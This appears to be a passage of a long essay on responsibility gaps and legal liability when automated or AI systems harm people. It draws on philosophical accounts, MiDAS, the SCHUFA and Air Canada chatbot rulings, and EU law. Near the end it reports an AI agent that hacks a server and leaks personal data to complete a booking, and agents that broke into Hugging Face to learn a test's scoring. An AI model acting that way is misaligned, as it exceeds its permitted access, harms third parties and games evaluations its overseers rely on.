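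3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because it isn't the kind of thing that people can sensibly blame.
5. So nobody is responsible.

The condition about control and foresight is close to Thompson's account, on which compulsion and ignorance excuse people. The claim about learning doesn't fit the ferry passenger's case. The agency's chain is fixed and doesn't learn, and an official could have entered one such case before the launch and found out what the chain does to people who come home by ferry.

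The version of the agency that runs on AI agents fits the argument better, though not quite for Matthias's reason. Operators usually keep a language model's internal settings fixed while it is in use, so it may learn nothing from one case to the next. But the manager still can't predict what the model will treat as serious doubt about someone's residence.

Even then, Thompson's stricter view of ignorance applies to the manager, who could have foreseen that the agents would wrongly suspend somebody. Someone who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though nobody could have said which child.

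Defenders of the gap have a good reply. Suppose the agency tests its agents on thousands of old cases, monitors the results and gives claimants a month to respond, but an agent still treats a return ferry ticket as proof that the passenger has emigrated. A caseworker who reasoned that badly would deserve blame, but the agent that now does the caseworker's job can't, and nobody at the agency was careless. Automation has then removed a person whom the passenger could rightly have blamed, and nobody has taken that person's place.

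### Four gaps in one stopped payment

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that people use the phrase "responsibility gap" for four different problems. All four could arise when the ferry passenger's payment stops:

| Gap | What is missing | In the ferry passenger's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The people who supplied the data, connected the components and set the threshold each took ordinary care |
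| Moral accountability | Anyone involved who can explain the harm to those who ask | The clerk who answers her call sees a score of 74 and doesn't know what produced it |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their use of public power to citizens | The head of the agency can't tell a parliamentary committee how many ferry travellers lost payments, or why |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job and are able to do it | The engineer thinks the policy staff will consider ferries, and they think she will |

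An organisation can close one of these gaps and leave another open. If the agency recorded what passed at each handoff, the clerk could tell the passenger why her payment stopped, but the explanation might reveal only a series of small, forgivable mistakes. HMRC's Child Benefit scheme had a gap in active responsibility because the project had no single senior owner. Its gap in public accountability was much smaller because the National Audit Office investigated and published its findings. HMRC used ordinary data matching, so these gaps can arise without AI.

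An agency could try to close the gap in active responsibility by naming one person who must prevent harm. If that person has no authority over the components, the agency has only chosen in advance who will take the blame as the "moral crumple zone". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons. In the passenger's case, this would require that a return ticket could change the result.

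### Whether a gap would matter

Other philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks those who fear such gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

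This view is attractive in the ferry passenger's case. Even if nobody deserves blame, the agency can restore her payment, cover her late-rent charge, explain the mistake and start using ferry data. People deal with storm damage similarly, without looking for a culprit.

But the agency chose its chain, saves money by using it and could switch it off, whereas nobody chooses to have a storm. Compensation also doesn't replace an explanation. Robodebt's victims won compensation, but critics still objected to the private hearings. Königs and Tigard are most convincing about errors that an organisation admits and corrects quickly.

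### Agency laundering

A responsibility gap may also be only apparent, and the appearance may be useful to somebody. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a university department chair who has the power to abolish a subject and wants to do so, but would like to avoid the anger of the people who teach it. The chair hands the decision to a committee whose members are certain to vote for abolition, and then tells the teachers that the committee decided.

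Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. It has five conditions:

1. Somebody is morally responsible for an area, such as a curriculum.
2. This person gives another person, body or process a part in causing what happens there.
3. The person presents that other party as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. This hides how much the person did to cause the result.
5. The person therefore fails to give a proper account of it.

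The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A chair might want the same result but appoint a committee because they believe decisions should be shared. That chair owes colleagues only an explanation for appointing the committee, and can give a truthful one.

Uber provides a similar contrast. Its app reminds drivers how close they are to their earnings goals, which keeps some working longer. Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering, because Uber openly explains the purpose. The app also predicts higher fares at busy times, but if enough drivers arrive in response, the higher fares disappear. Uber's chief executive at the time said the market set the price, although Uber had designed both the pricing and the predictions that drew the drivers in.

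In an example from government, Houston's school district dismissed teachers on the basis of scores from EVAAS, a statistical program. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress, but this was mostly irrelevant because a student's progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association had noted that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores. The explanation the teachers received therefore did not justify their dismissal.

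A person can provide the cover too, as Cigna's doctors did if the disputed reporting about their signatures is accurate.

The concept of agency laundering can't be used to refute Matthias, because its first condition assumes that somebody is responsible. It does give outsiders a reason to doubt an organisation that claims nobody is responsible. In Robodebt, for example, an apparent gap in responsibility shrank once the Royal Commission obtained the government's documents. However, Rubel and colleagues also apply the term to organisations that were merely negligent, and "laundering" seems a harsh word for officials who never considered who would explain the results.

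### What each company in a chain can see

Organisations that rent components have another reason to plead ignorance. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a company in an algorithmic supply chain generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further away, but often none beyond that. They call this limit the accountability horizon. The companies in the chain can also change from case to case. For example, when a service detects a face in a video, it may trigger another company's recognition service, which has its own suppliers.

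A provider knows how it trained and tested a model but not all the uses its customers will make of it, while a deployer knows its own use but usually can't inspect the model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both sides, or has enough control over them, to assess the risks.

Control is also uneven. A large provider hardly depends on any one customer, while the customer may be unable to operate without the provider. Providers can therefore offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts in which they reserve the right to change or withdraw a service and disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it.

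On Matthias's account, both companies might escape responsibility, because each lacks some of the control and foresight that responsibility requires. But their ignorance comes from their business arrangements, not from how learning machines work, and they could reduce it by asking questions. A small charity that rents a language model may be unable to make the provider answer, but a national benefit agency can refuse to sign a contract until the provider does, so ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the agency.

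### Who could have prevented it

Whether a group has a responsibility gap also depends on how its members' choices combine, which researchers have studied mathematically. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. They base this on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. They credit the principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, although he stated it in 1969 in order to argue against it.

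Jiang and Naumov give the example of two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both factories pollute. If both do, both are responsible, because each could have guaranteed the fish's survival by not polluting. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility, a formal term meaning only that more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. It implies nothing about anyone's state of mind. If a bad outcome occurs and no agent is responsible, there is a responsibility gap.

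The invented agency has the same structure if it stops a payment only when an airline match and a bank match both flag the claimant. The matches make no choices, so the agents are the two offices that run them, and each office decides whether to send its flag. The two offices are both responsible if they both send one.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov also consider factories that each have enough pollutant to kill the fish alone. For the agency, this means that a single flag stops the payment. The result then depends on whether the bank office knows what the airline office did:

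| Flags sent | Two flags needed | One flag enough, offices act at the same time | One flag enough, bank office acts second and knows the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Payment stops, both offices responsible | Payment stops, neither responsible | Payment stops, neither responsible |
| Airline only | Payment continues | Payment stops, neither responsible | Payment stops, neither responsible |
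| Bank only | Payment continues | Payment stops, neither responsible | Payment stops, bank office responsible |

It seems wrong that neither office is responsible when both send a flag and either flag would have been enough to suspend the payment. The definition gives this result because neither office could have guaranteed that the payment would continue. It also leaves out what an office knows, so an office that sends a flag in good faith counts as responsible if it could have prevented the suspension. The definition therefore measures power to prevent harm, which is only one part of what makes someone blameworthy.

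#### The price of having one responsible person

An agency might want exactly one person to be responsible for each outcome. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider processes in which agents act one after another and each knows what the earlier ones did. An agent is a dictator at some point in the process if, from there, the agent can bring about any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. In an elected dictatorship, every route through the process includes a point at which some agent is a dictator. Naumov and Tao prove that only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion of responsibility. With just two agents, avoiding it requires one of them to be a dictator from the start.

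Suppose the office that runs the airline match sends flagged claimants to a caseworker, who decides whether to suspend their payments. Everyone else keeps their payments automatically. Both the office and the caseworker could have prevented a wrong suspension, so both are responsible. The agency could make the caseworker solely responsible by letting her decide all 100,000 cases, with the flag as advice.

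That would make blame easier to assign but leave the ferry passenger less safe, because the caseworker could then suspend her without a flag. Naumov and Tao regard diffusion as generally undesirable, but for the passenger it means a second party could have stopped the mistake.

Responsibility can be diffused across agents even in an elected dictatorship. In Naumov and Tao's simplified model of American lawmaking, Congress is a dictator because it can override any veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because each could have made it law. Naumov and Tao deny in their introduction that this system is an elected dictatorship, but it meets their formal definition of one.

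They also point out that a majority vote on paper avoids diffusion without a dictator. The theorem doesn't cover such a vote because the voters act at the same time. But with three or more voters, nobody can guarantee the result alone, so the vote avoids diffusion only because nobody is responsible.

#### When the order matters

Having agents act in a known order can shrink a gap, as the last column of the table shows, but doesn't always remove it. Jiang and Naumov give the example of American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses first, the governor isn't responsible because he or she can't overrule it. The board isn't responsible either, because the governor might have refused anyway. Having agents act in order also can't remove diffusion that exists when they act at the same time, since any agent who could guarantee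 that the harm was prevented can still do so.

Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a process for gaps or diffusion is, in general, very hard even for a computer. An auditor could check two offices by hand, but shouldn't expect a quick method that works for any arrangement of several hundred agents.

### A proposed limit on accountability

A more sweeping claim comes from Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*. They borrow Cobbe and colleagues' phrase, or arrived at it independently, for a level of AI autonomy above which no acceptable division of responsibility exists. An acceptable division must satisfy four axioms:

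- **Attributability:** an agent has a share only if its action affected the chance of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** an agent's share is no larger than the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one agent has a share above some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Their theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI agents, such as agents that adapt to a caseworker's corrections. An AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such product in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can predict some of its outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has k members, their shares can total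 at most k(1 − Λ), but Completeness requires a total of 1. No division is possible when

Λ > 1 − 1/k.

With three members, the limit is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can have a share of at most 0.3, which leaves at least 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

The theorem does not apply to chains without feedback, including the invented agency's original chain. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems but acknowledge that this checks only the model's consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

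A critic should reject the Foreseeability Bound first. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The shooter could have predicted the death with a probability of only one in six, so the bound limits his share of responsibility to about 17%. Nobody else contributed, yet Completeness requires the shares to total 100%. The axioms therefore conflict in a case with one person, no AI and no feedback. Most people would blame the shooter fully, because a one-in-six chance of killing someone was reason enough not to fire. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that acceptable divisions exist below their limit, but their proof assumes that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1, which excludes such cases.

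Completeness is doubtful too, because two people who plan and commit a robbery together can each be fully to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it by citing the legal rule that can make each of several wrongdoers liable for an entire loss. But that rule counts against Completeness, since two full shares add up to 2. The central proof does not use Non-Vacuity. Attributability is reasonable, although Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if this condition applies to the group as a whole.

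### Blame for building the chain

These calculations cover agents who act inside a system, but not the person who built it. She may deserve blame for building a chain whose outcomes nobody would answer for, even if she isn't to blame for a particular outcome.

Jiang and Naumov give a formal counterpart to this idea. An agent has second-order responsibility if a harm occurs for which nobody is responsible in their ordinary sense, and the agent could have guaranteed that this would not happen. In their example, a conference paper goes unreviewed. If the organiser assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. Otherwise nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense, but the organiser has second-order responsibility because they could have assigned it to someone.

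There is a proof that when n agents each act once in a fixed sequence, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n, provided that some combination of choices would have avoided the harm. Responsibility of a very high order would be of little use to a claimant, but second-order responsibility describes a familiar kind of fault.

To include the designer of the benefit agency's chain, suppose she acts first and must choose between automatic suspension and a reviewer with real power to refuse it. With a reviewer, the ferry passenger's payment might still be stopped by mistake, but somebody would be responsible for the mistake. If the designer chooses automatic suspension and the payment stops, she has second-order responsibility.

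This kind of blame requires much less foresight than Matthias had in mind. The designer only has to know that some people will wrongly lose payments and that she has given nobody the duty and power to answer them. She doesn't have to predict ferries or the reasoning of a language model. The blame also doesn't depend on luck. Two officials who build identical chains are equally at fault for building them, even if one works in a country where nobody travels by ferry. An auditor could raise the problem on launch day, before anyone has lost a payment.

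A designer who appoints a capable reviewer, tests the agents and gives claimants time to reply may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. If an agent then misreads a ferry ticket and the reviewer misses the error despite taking care, perhaps nobody is to blame for the passenger's lost payment. By contrast, HMRC postponed its payroll check, Human Services kept averaging income despite the tribunal rulings, and OpenAI resumed its tests despite an earlier breach.

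## Who is legally liable

Deciding who is to blame for a harm doesn't settle who has to pay for it. A court can order a company to compensate someone even if everyone there was careful. It can also dismiss a claim against officials whose system it considers indefensible. American judges did this in a case about MiDAS, software that accused tens of thousands of unemployed people in Michigan of fraud.

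### What a negligence claim must prove

Negligence is the usual claim against somebody who caused harm through carelessness. In common-law countries, such as the United States, Canada and Singapore, the claimant has to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed her a duty to take care.
2. The defendant breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been.
3. The breach caused her loss.
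4. The loss was of a kind that the defendant could have foreseen.

If the ferry passenger sued over the late-rent charge she had to pay when the invented agency stopped her payment, her first difficulty would be showing that anyone owed her a duty of care. Courts hesitate to make people protect strangers from purely financial loss, and the airline that supplied her record does not know about her claim. Courts also often hesitate to impose a duty of care on public bodies carrying out statutory functions.

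Breach is hard to prove because each organisation can defend its own component. The supplier of the data match can show that it kept its promise to flag no more than 5% of honest claimants. The passenger would do better to challenge how the components were connected. The agency, not a supplier, chose to let a flag that was wrong 85% of the time stop people's payments.

To decide causation, courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's breach. If either of two careless flags would have been enough to stop the payment, each supplier can argue that the other's flag would have stopped it anyway. Courts have exceptions for such cases, but the claimant also has to show who did what. Suppose experts agree that one of three careless suppliers caused the claimant's loss by corrupting her record, and put the chances at 40%, 35% and 25%. No supplier is more likely than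 not to have caused the loss, so under the ordinary rule she loses against all three.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his to avoid liability. A claimant harmed by a chain of suppliers could ask a court to shift the burden of proof in the same way, but she would first have to prove that every supplier was careless.

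Foreseeability requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. An official who never thought of ferries could still have foreseen that honest travellers would lose payments.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant doesn't have to prove a breach of duty, but she still has to prove that she suffered a loss and that the defendant's product or activity caused it. If the claim is about a product, she usually also has to prove that it was defective.

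The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by the technology chief of Singapore's government technology agency, objects that strict liability would discourage testing, because a company would owe the same whether or not it had tested its AI agent thoroughly. That is true of a single accident, but a company that tests should have fewer accidents. Suppose two companies each handle 10,000 cases, and each mistake costs $1,000 in compensation. If the careful company makes 10 mistakes and the careless one makes 100, they pay $10,000 and $100,000. The incentive to test would disappear only if victims rarely claimed, or if an insurer charged both companies the same premium.

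A better objection to strict liability is that it may fall on an organization that can't prevent the harm. For example, a small charity that rents a language model can't retrain it, however much the charity has to pay in damages.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Judge David Lawson, who heard the main federal case about it, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules that the agency called logic trees. In December 2020 he set out how it worked in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*:

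1. MiDAS compared employers' records with people's benefit claims and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If the person didn't reply in time, it found that he or she had intentionally committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person indicated that any false information was unintentional.
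4. It sent notices of the finding, ended benefits on any active claim and demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it took tax refunds to cover the debt. If those weren't enough, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way of assessing. Staff could carry out any of these stages except producing the questionnaire, but they had to use the same logic trees to decide a case. So a person's name in the file didn't mean that anyone had considered whether the claimant had lied.

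Patti Cahoo's former employer told the agency that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. An examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account almost a year after her benefits had ended. She didn't answer it. More than a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and ignoring letters in her account because she was no longer claiming benefits.

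The agency also used averaging, the method behind Robodebt, when an employer didn't respond and the claimant had no credible record of earnings.

#### How often it was wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found 93% wrong. The 93% covers only cases that the computer had decided, according to the Associated Press (2017), though news stories often apply it to every case. A later announcement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives a much lower figure. The agency was then reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from the same period, and had reversed the fraud finding in 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. The two batches probably differed in how much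 staff had been involved.

The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) also criticised the system. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge reached more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges sided with the agency in only 21% of the appeals that did not concern fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a second audit found the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them.

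The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In an early lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection of the automated debts and review the findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### The state, its officials and its vendors

Cahoo and four others sued three companies and many agency staff in 2017. They sued under a federal statute that lets people claim damages from anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with a state's authority. They argued that Michigan had taken their property without the proper notice and chance to be heard that due process requires. American courts decide causation in such cases by the same rules as in negligence claims.

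Other claimants sued the agency itself under Michigan's constitution. The results were very different:

| Defendant | Part in the system | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SAS, a software company | Supplied separate fraud alerts from June 2015 | Judge dismissed the claim in 2020 |
| CSG, a consultancy | Advised on fraud policy and managed the project | Judge let the claim continue in 2021, settlement in 2024 |
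| FAST, a software company | Built and maintained MiDAS | Judge let the claim continue in 2021, settlement in 2024 |
| Three agency managers | Ran debt collection and related work | Judge dismissed the claims in 2021 |
| The agency's director and its head of policy | Approved forms and policies | Appeal court gave them immunity in 2023 |
| The agency itself | Ran the whole system | State's highest court allowed a claim for damages in 2022 |

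#### Three companies

Lawson found in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) that SAS was not liable because its software went live after the agency had accused all five claimants. The software also only produced alerts for the agency to investigate. The claimants had given up on this part of the case by the time of the ruling.

CSG and FAST both argued that the state had the final say over MiDAS. Judge Lawson replied in his March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) that someone who contributes to a harm doesn't escape liability just because others contributed too. He said it was enough that the state's later conduct was foreseeable, and that a state that hires an expert consultant can be expected to take its advice.

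The case against CSG was stronger. CSG had recommended averaging, which the agency adopted, and had told the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to accuse people of fraud. It had also helped write the specification for software able to decide cases "without staff intervention". But CSG had also recommended a safer system, in which MiDAS would suggest a decision and an examiner would review it, and the agency ignored that advice.

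FAST had written the code, and the agency had supplied the logic trees. Lawson thought FAST's argument about control was stronger than CSG's but still left it to a jury, because FAST had built almost all of the system and promised that it would comply with the law. FAST also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" that anyone could sue. Appeal judges had already pointed out that "MiDAS did not create itself" when they addressed this argument in 2019.

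*Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that the claimants dropped their suit against the contractors in January 2024, so no jury decided it. The rulings show that suppliers of components can face trial for what a government does with those components, but no court found that CSG or FAST had to pay.

#### Officials and the state

The three managers whom Lawson dismissed from the case each worked on one part of the process. Debra Singleton ran debt collection but had no power to stop it. When callers disputed their debts, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. Lawson found no evidence that any of the three had approved the unlawful forms or policies.

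That left Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who headed the policy group. Moffett-Massey's name appeared on the questionnaires under the words "authorized by". Geskey said he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and his advice "went unheeded", though he later drafted a letter to the federal government defending automatic decisions.

In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit gave both officials qualified immunity. Under this American doctrine, officials pay damages only if they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. The judges agreed that states may not cut off someone's current benefits without a hearing. But the four remaining claimants had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. They lost money only months or years later, after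 notices and a chance to appeal, and no earlier case had clearly condemned that.

Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that it made no sense to let a computer make findings about intent. He also said that automatic decision-making wasn't at issue in the appeal, and that he would have decided the case the same way if people had done all the work. Judge Alice Batchelder dissented, arguing that the harm happened when the agency declared the claimants guilty, before they knew of any accusation, and that a jury should have heard the evidence against the two officials.

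The majority's reading of immunity is defensible, but it works badly for people harmed by an unfamiliar arrangement, who are the least likely to find an earlier case with similar facts. This case won't help the next claimants much either, because the majority did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

Suing the state was more promising. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refund even though he had protested in time. It later accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of seven judges held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy.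 Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test that weighs several factors, and thought it ruled out damages in this case.

The majority also held that the state can be liable for what its agents do, whether or not they were following official policy. A claimant doesn't have to find one official who knew enough and had enough power. Finding such an official was the difficulty in *Cahoo*. The ruling didn't decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights. Bridge Michigan reports that the state settled a class action over the system for $20 million that autumn.

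### When a score is already a decision

The companies in *Cahoo* argued over who had caused a decision, whereas SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, argued that it had not made one. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description but said the rest was a trade secret.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. Exceptions include decisions that a statute authorises with suitable safeguards.

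In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The court relied partly on evidence that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

The lender made the decision but couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. SCHUFA knew, but under its own interpretation it would have had no duty to explain because it hadn't made the decision. Under the ruling, the company that has the information can also have the duty to explain it. The ruling doesn't ban scoring, and it leaves room for argument about whether a score counts as a decision when a lender combines it with other evidence. In the invented agency, where a score of 70 always suspends the payment, the score would clearly count as one.

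A second case, about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, concerned how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held, in case C-203/22, that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that sending her the formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides what the customer can see.

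An explanation of this kind could be more useful to the ferry passenger than damages. If the agency had to tell her that a recorded return journey would have changed her score, she would know to send in her ferry ticket. The GDPR also allows people to claim compensation, including for distress, but they have to prove actual damage.

### The chatbot and its owner

Companies have also tried to avoid responsibility for what their own software does. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, as another page of its website explained. When the airline refused to pay, he went to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

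In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the airline's chatbot was part of its website and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It found that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The Business Times attributes the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline, but the wording is the tribunal's. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

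The case is a simple example of negligence. The airline owed its customer a duty, he relied on the chatbot's answer, and the loss was easy to calculate. The small tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case didn't involve an AI agent that acted by itself. But the reasoning addresses a problem that such agents create. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work. If it replaces a clerk with software, it might claim that it isn't liable because no employee was careless. Treating the software as part of the company's own service rules out that argument.

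California has a similar rule. Under AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable, so claimants still have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was more at fault. In a chain of systems, they would probably blame their suppliers instead of the AI. The law also defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, which probably excludes fixed rules such as those in MiDAS.

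#### An agent that hacks a server

A discussion paper from May 2026 considers how the elements of negligence apply when an AI agent does something nobody expected. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and digital services, convened the group of lawyers and technologists that produced it. In one of the paper's examples, described in The Business Times, a woman tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. Its recorded reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it assumed she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

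The people whose data leaked could consider suing the woman, the company that deployed the agent or the company that built the model. Contracts may settle who pays among those companies, but don't bind the victims. The model's builder may never have heard of the server, which would make a duty to the server's users hard to establish. The cause could be the woman's instruction, a missing safeguard or something in the model's training, and outsiders can't easily find out which. AB 316 would stop a defendant from blaming the agent's autonomy, but would not help the victims prove a duty or the cause.

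Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle to liability than The Business Times suggests. It doubts that anyone could predict that booking a class would lead to a cyberattack. That doubt was reasonable in 2022, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. A company that gives an agent access to a network can now hardly say that nobody could have expected the agent to hack something.

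In an earlier Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program had made cryptocurrency deals at about 250 times the market rate. The judges asked what its programmer had known and intended. That made sense because the program did only what he had programmed it to do. Courts can't simply apply the same approach to a language model, because there may be no programmer whose intentions cover the act.

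### What European law adds

The EU has the most detailed rules, but much of what they contain is about preventing harm, not paying for it. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives different duties to providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses people for public benefits or credit:

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manages risks and checks the quality of training data | Follows the provider's instructions |
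| Documents the system and builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Appoints overseers with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Has the system assessed before selling it | Monitors the system and reports serious problems |

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. For example, a benefits agency that used a general-purpose language model to decide who was eligible would take on those duties itself.

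These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect in July postponed them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't apply to systems that only execute rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. Regulators can fine companies that break the Act, but it gives victims no right to compensation.

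The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Software counts as a product, including AI that a company supplies over the internet. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim the full loss from either manufacturer without working out each one's share. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

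This would solve several of the ferry passenger's problems if the directive covered her loss. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a missed payment or discrimination. Someone who became psychiatrically ill after a false debt notice might have a claim, while someone who only lost the money would not.

The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants recover some of the remaining losses through fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each member state's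 law.

### Losses that nobody has to pay for

The ferry passenger is probably the most typical victim, and her legal position is weak almost everywhere. She can appeal and get her benefit back, but she may have no practical way to recover the late-rent charge. The sum is too small to cover the cost of a lawyer, let alone an expert on data matching. Moffatt recovered a similar sum because he had access to a cheap tribunal and one company was responsible for everything he had seen.

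A class action can make small claims worth bringing, as Robodebt's settlements show, but the claimants need to have enough in common. In *Cahoo*, Judge Lawson refused to let the case continue as a class action, so a lawsuit brought on behalf of thousands ended up covering four people, each with a separate history. The contractors settled in 2024, almost seven years after the lawsuit began.

Some people have no claim even in theory. Ana was rarely shown the job advertisement because a seller of household goods kept outbidding the employer, and she may never learn that it existed. If she did, the employer could show that it had treated her exactly like Ben, and the seller never considered her for a job. Discrimination law in some countries covers neutral practices with unequal effects, but a claimant has to identify the practice and the organisation responsible for it. Investors who sold during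 the Flash Crash had a similar difficulty, since most of the programs involved had followed ordinary trading rules.

Making the deployer liable for harm caused anywhere in the chain would help many of the other victims. The deployer chose the components and knows its suppliers, so it is better placed than a victim to recover the money from them. *Bauserman* comes close to this rule for the state of Michigan, and *Moffatt* comes close to it for a company's own website. Deployers with little bargaining power would need insurance or fairer contracts. The rule would not help Ana, because she can't seek compensation for a harm she doesn't know about.

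## Tracing a harm and preventing the next one

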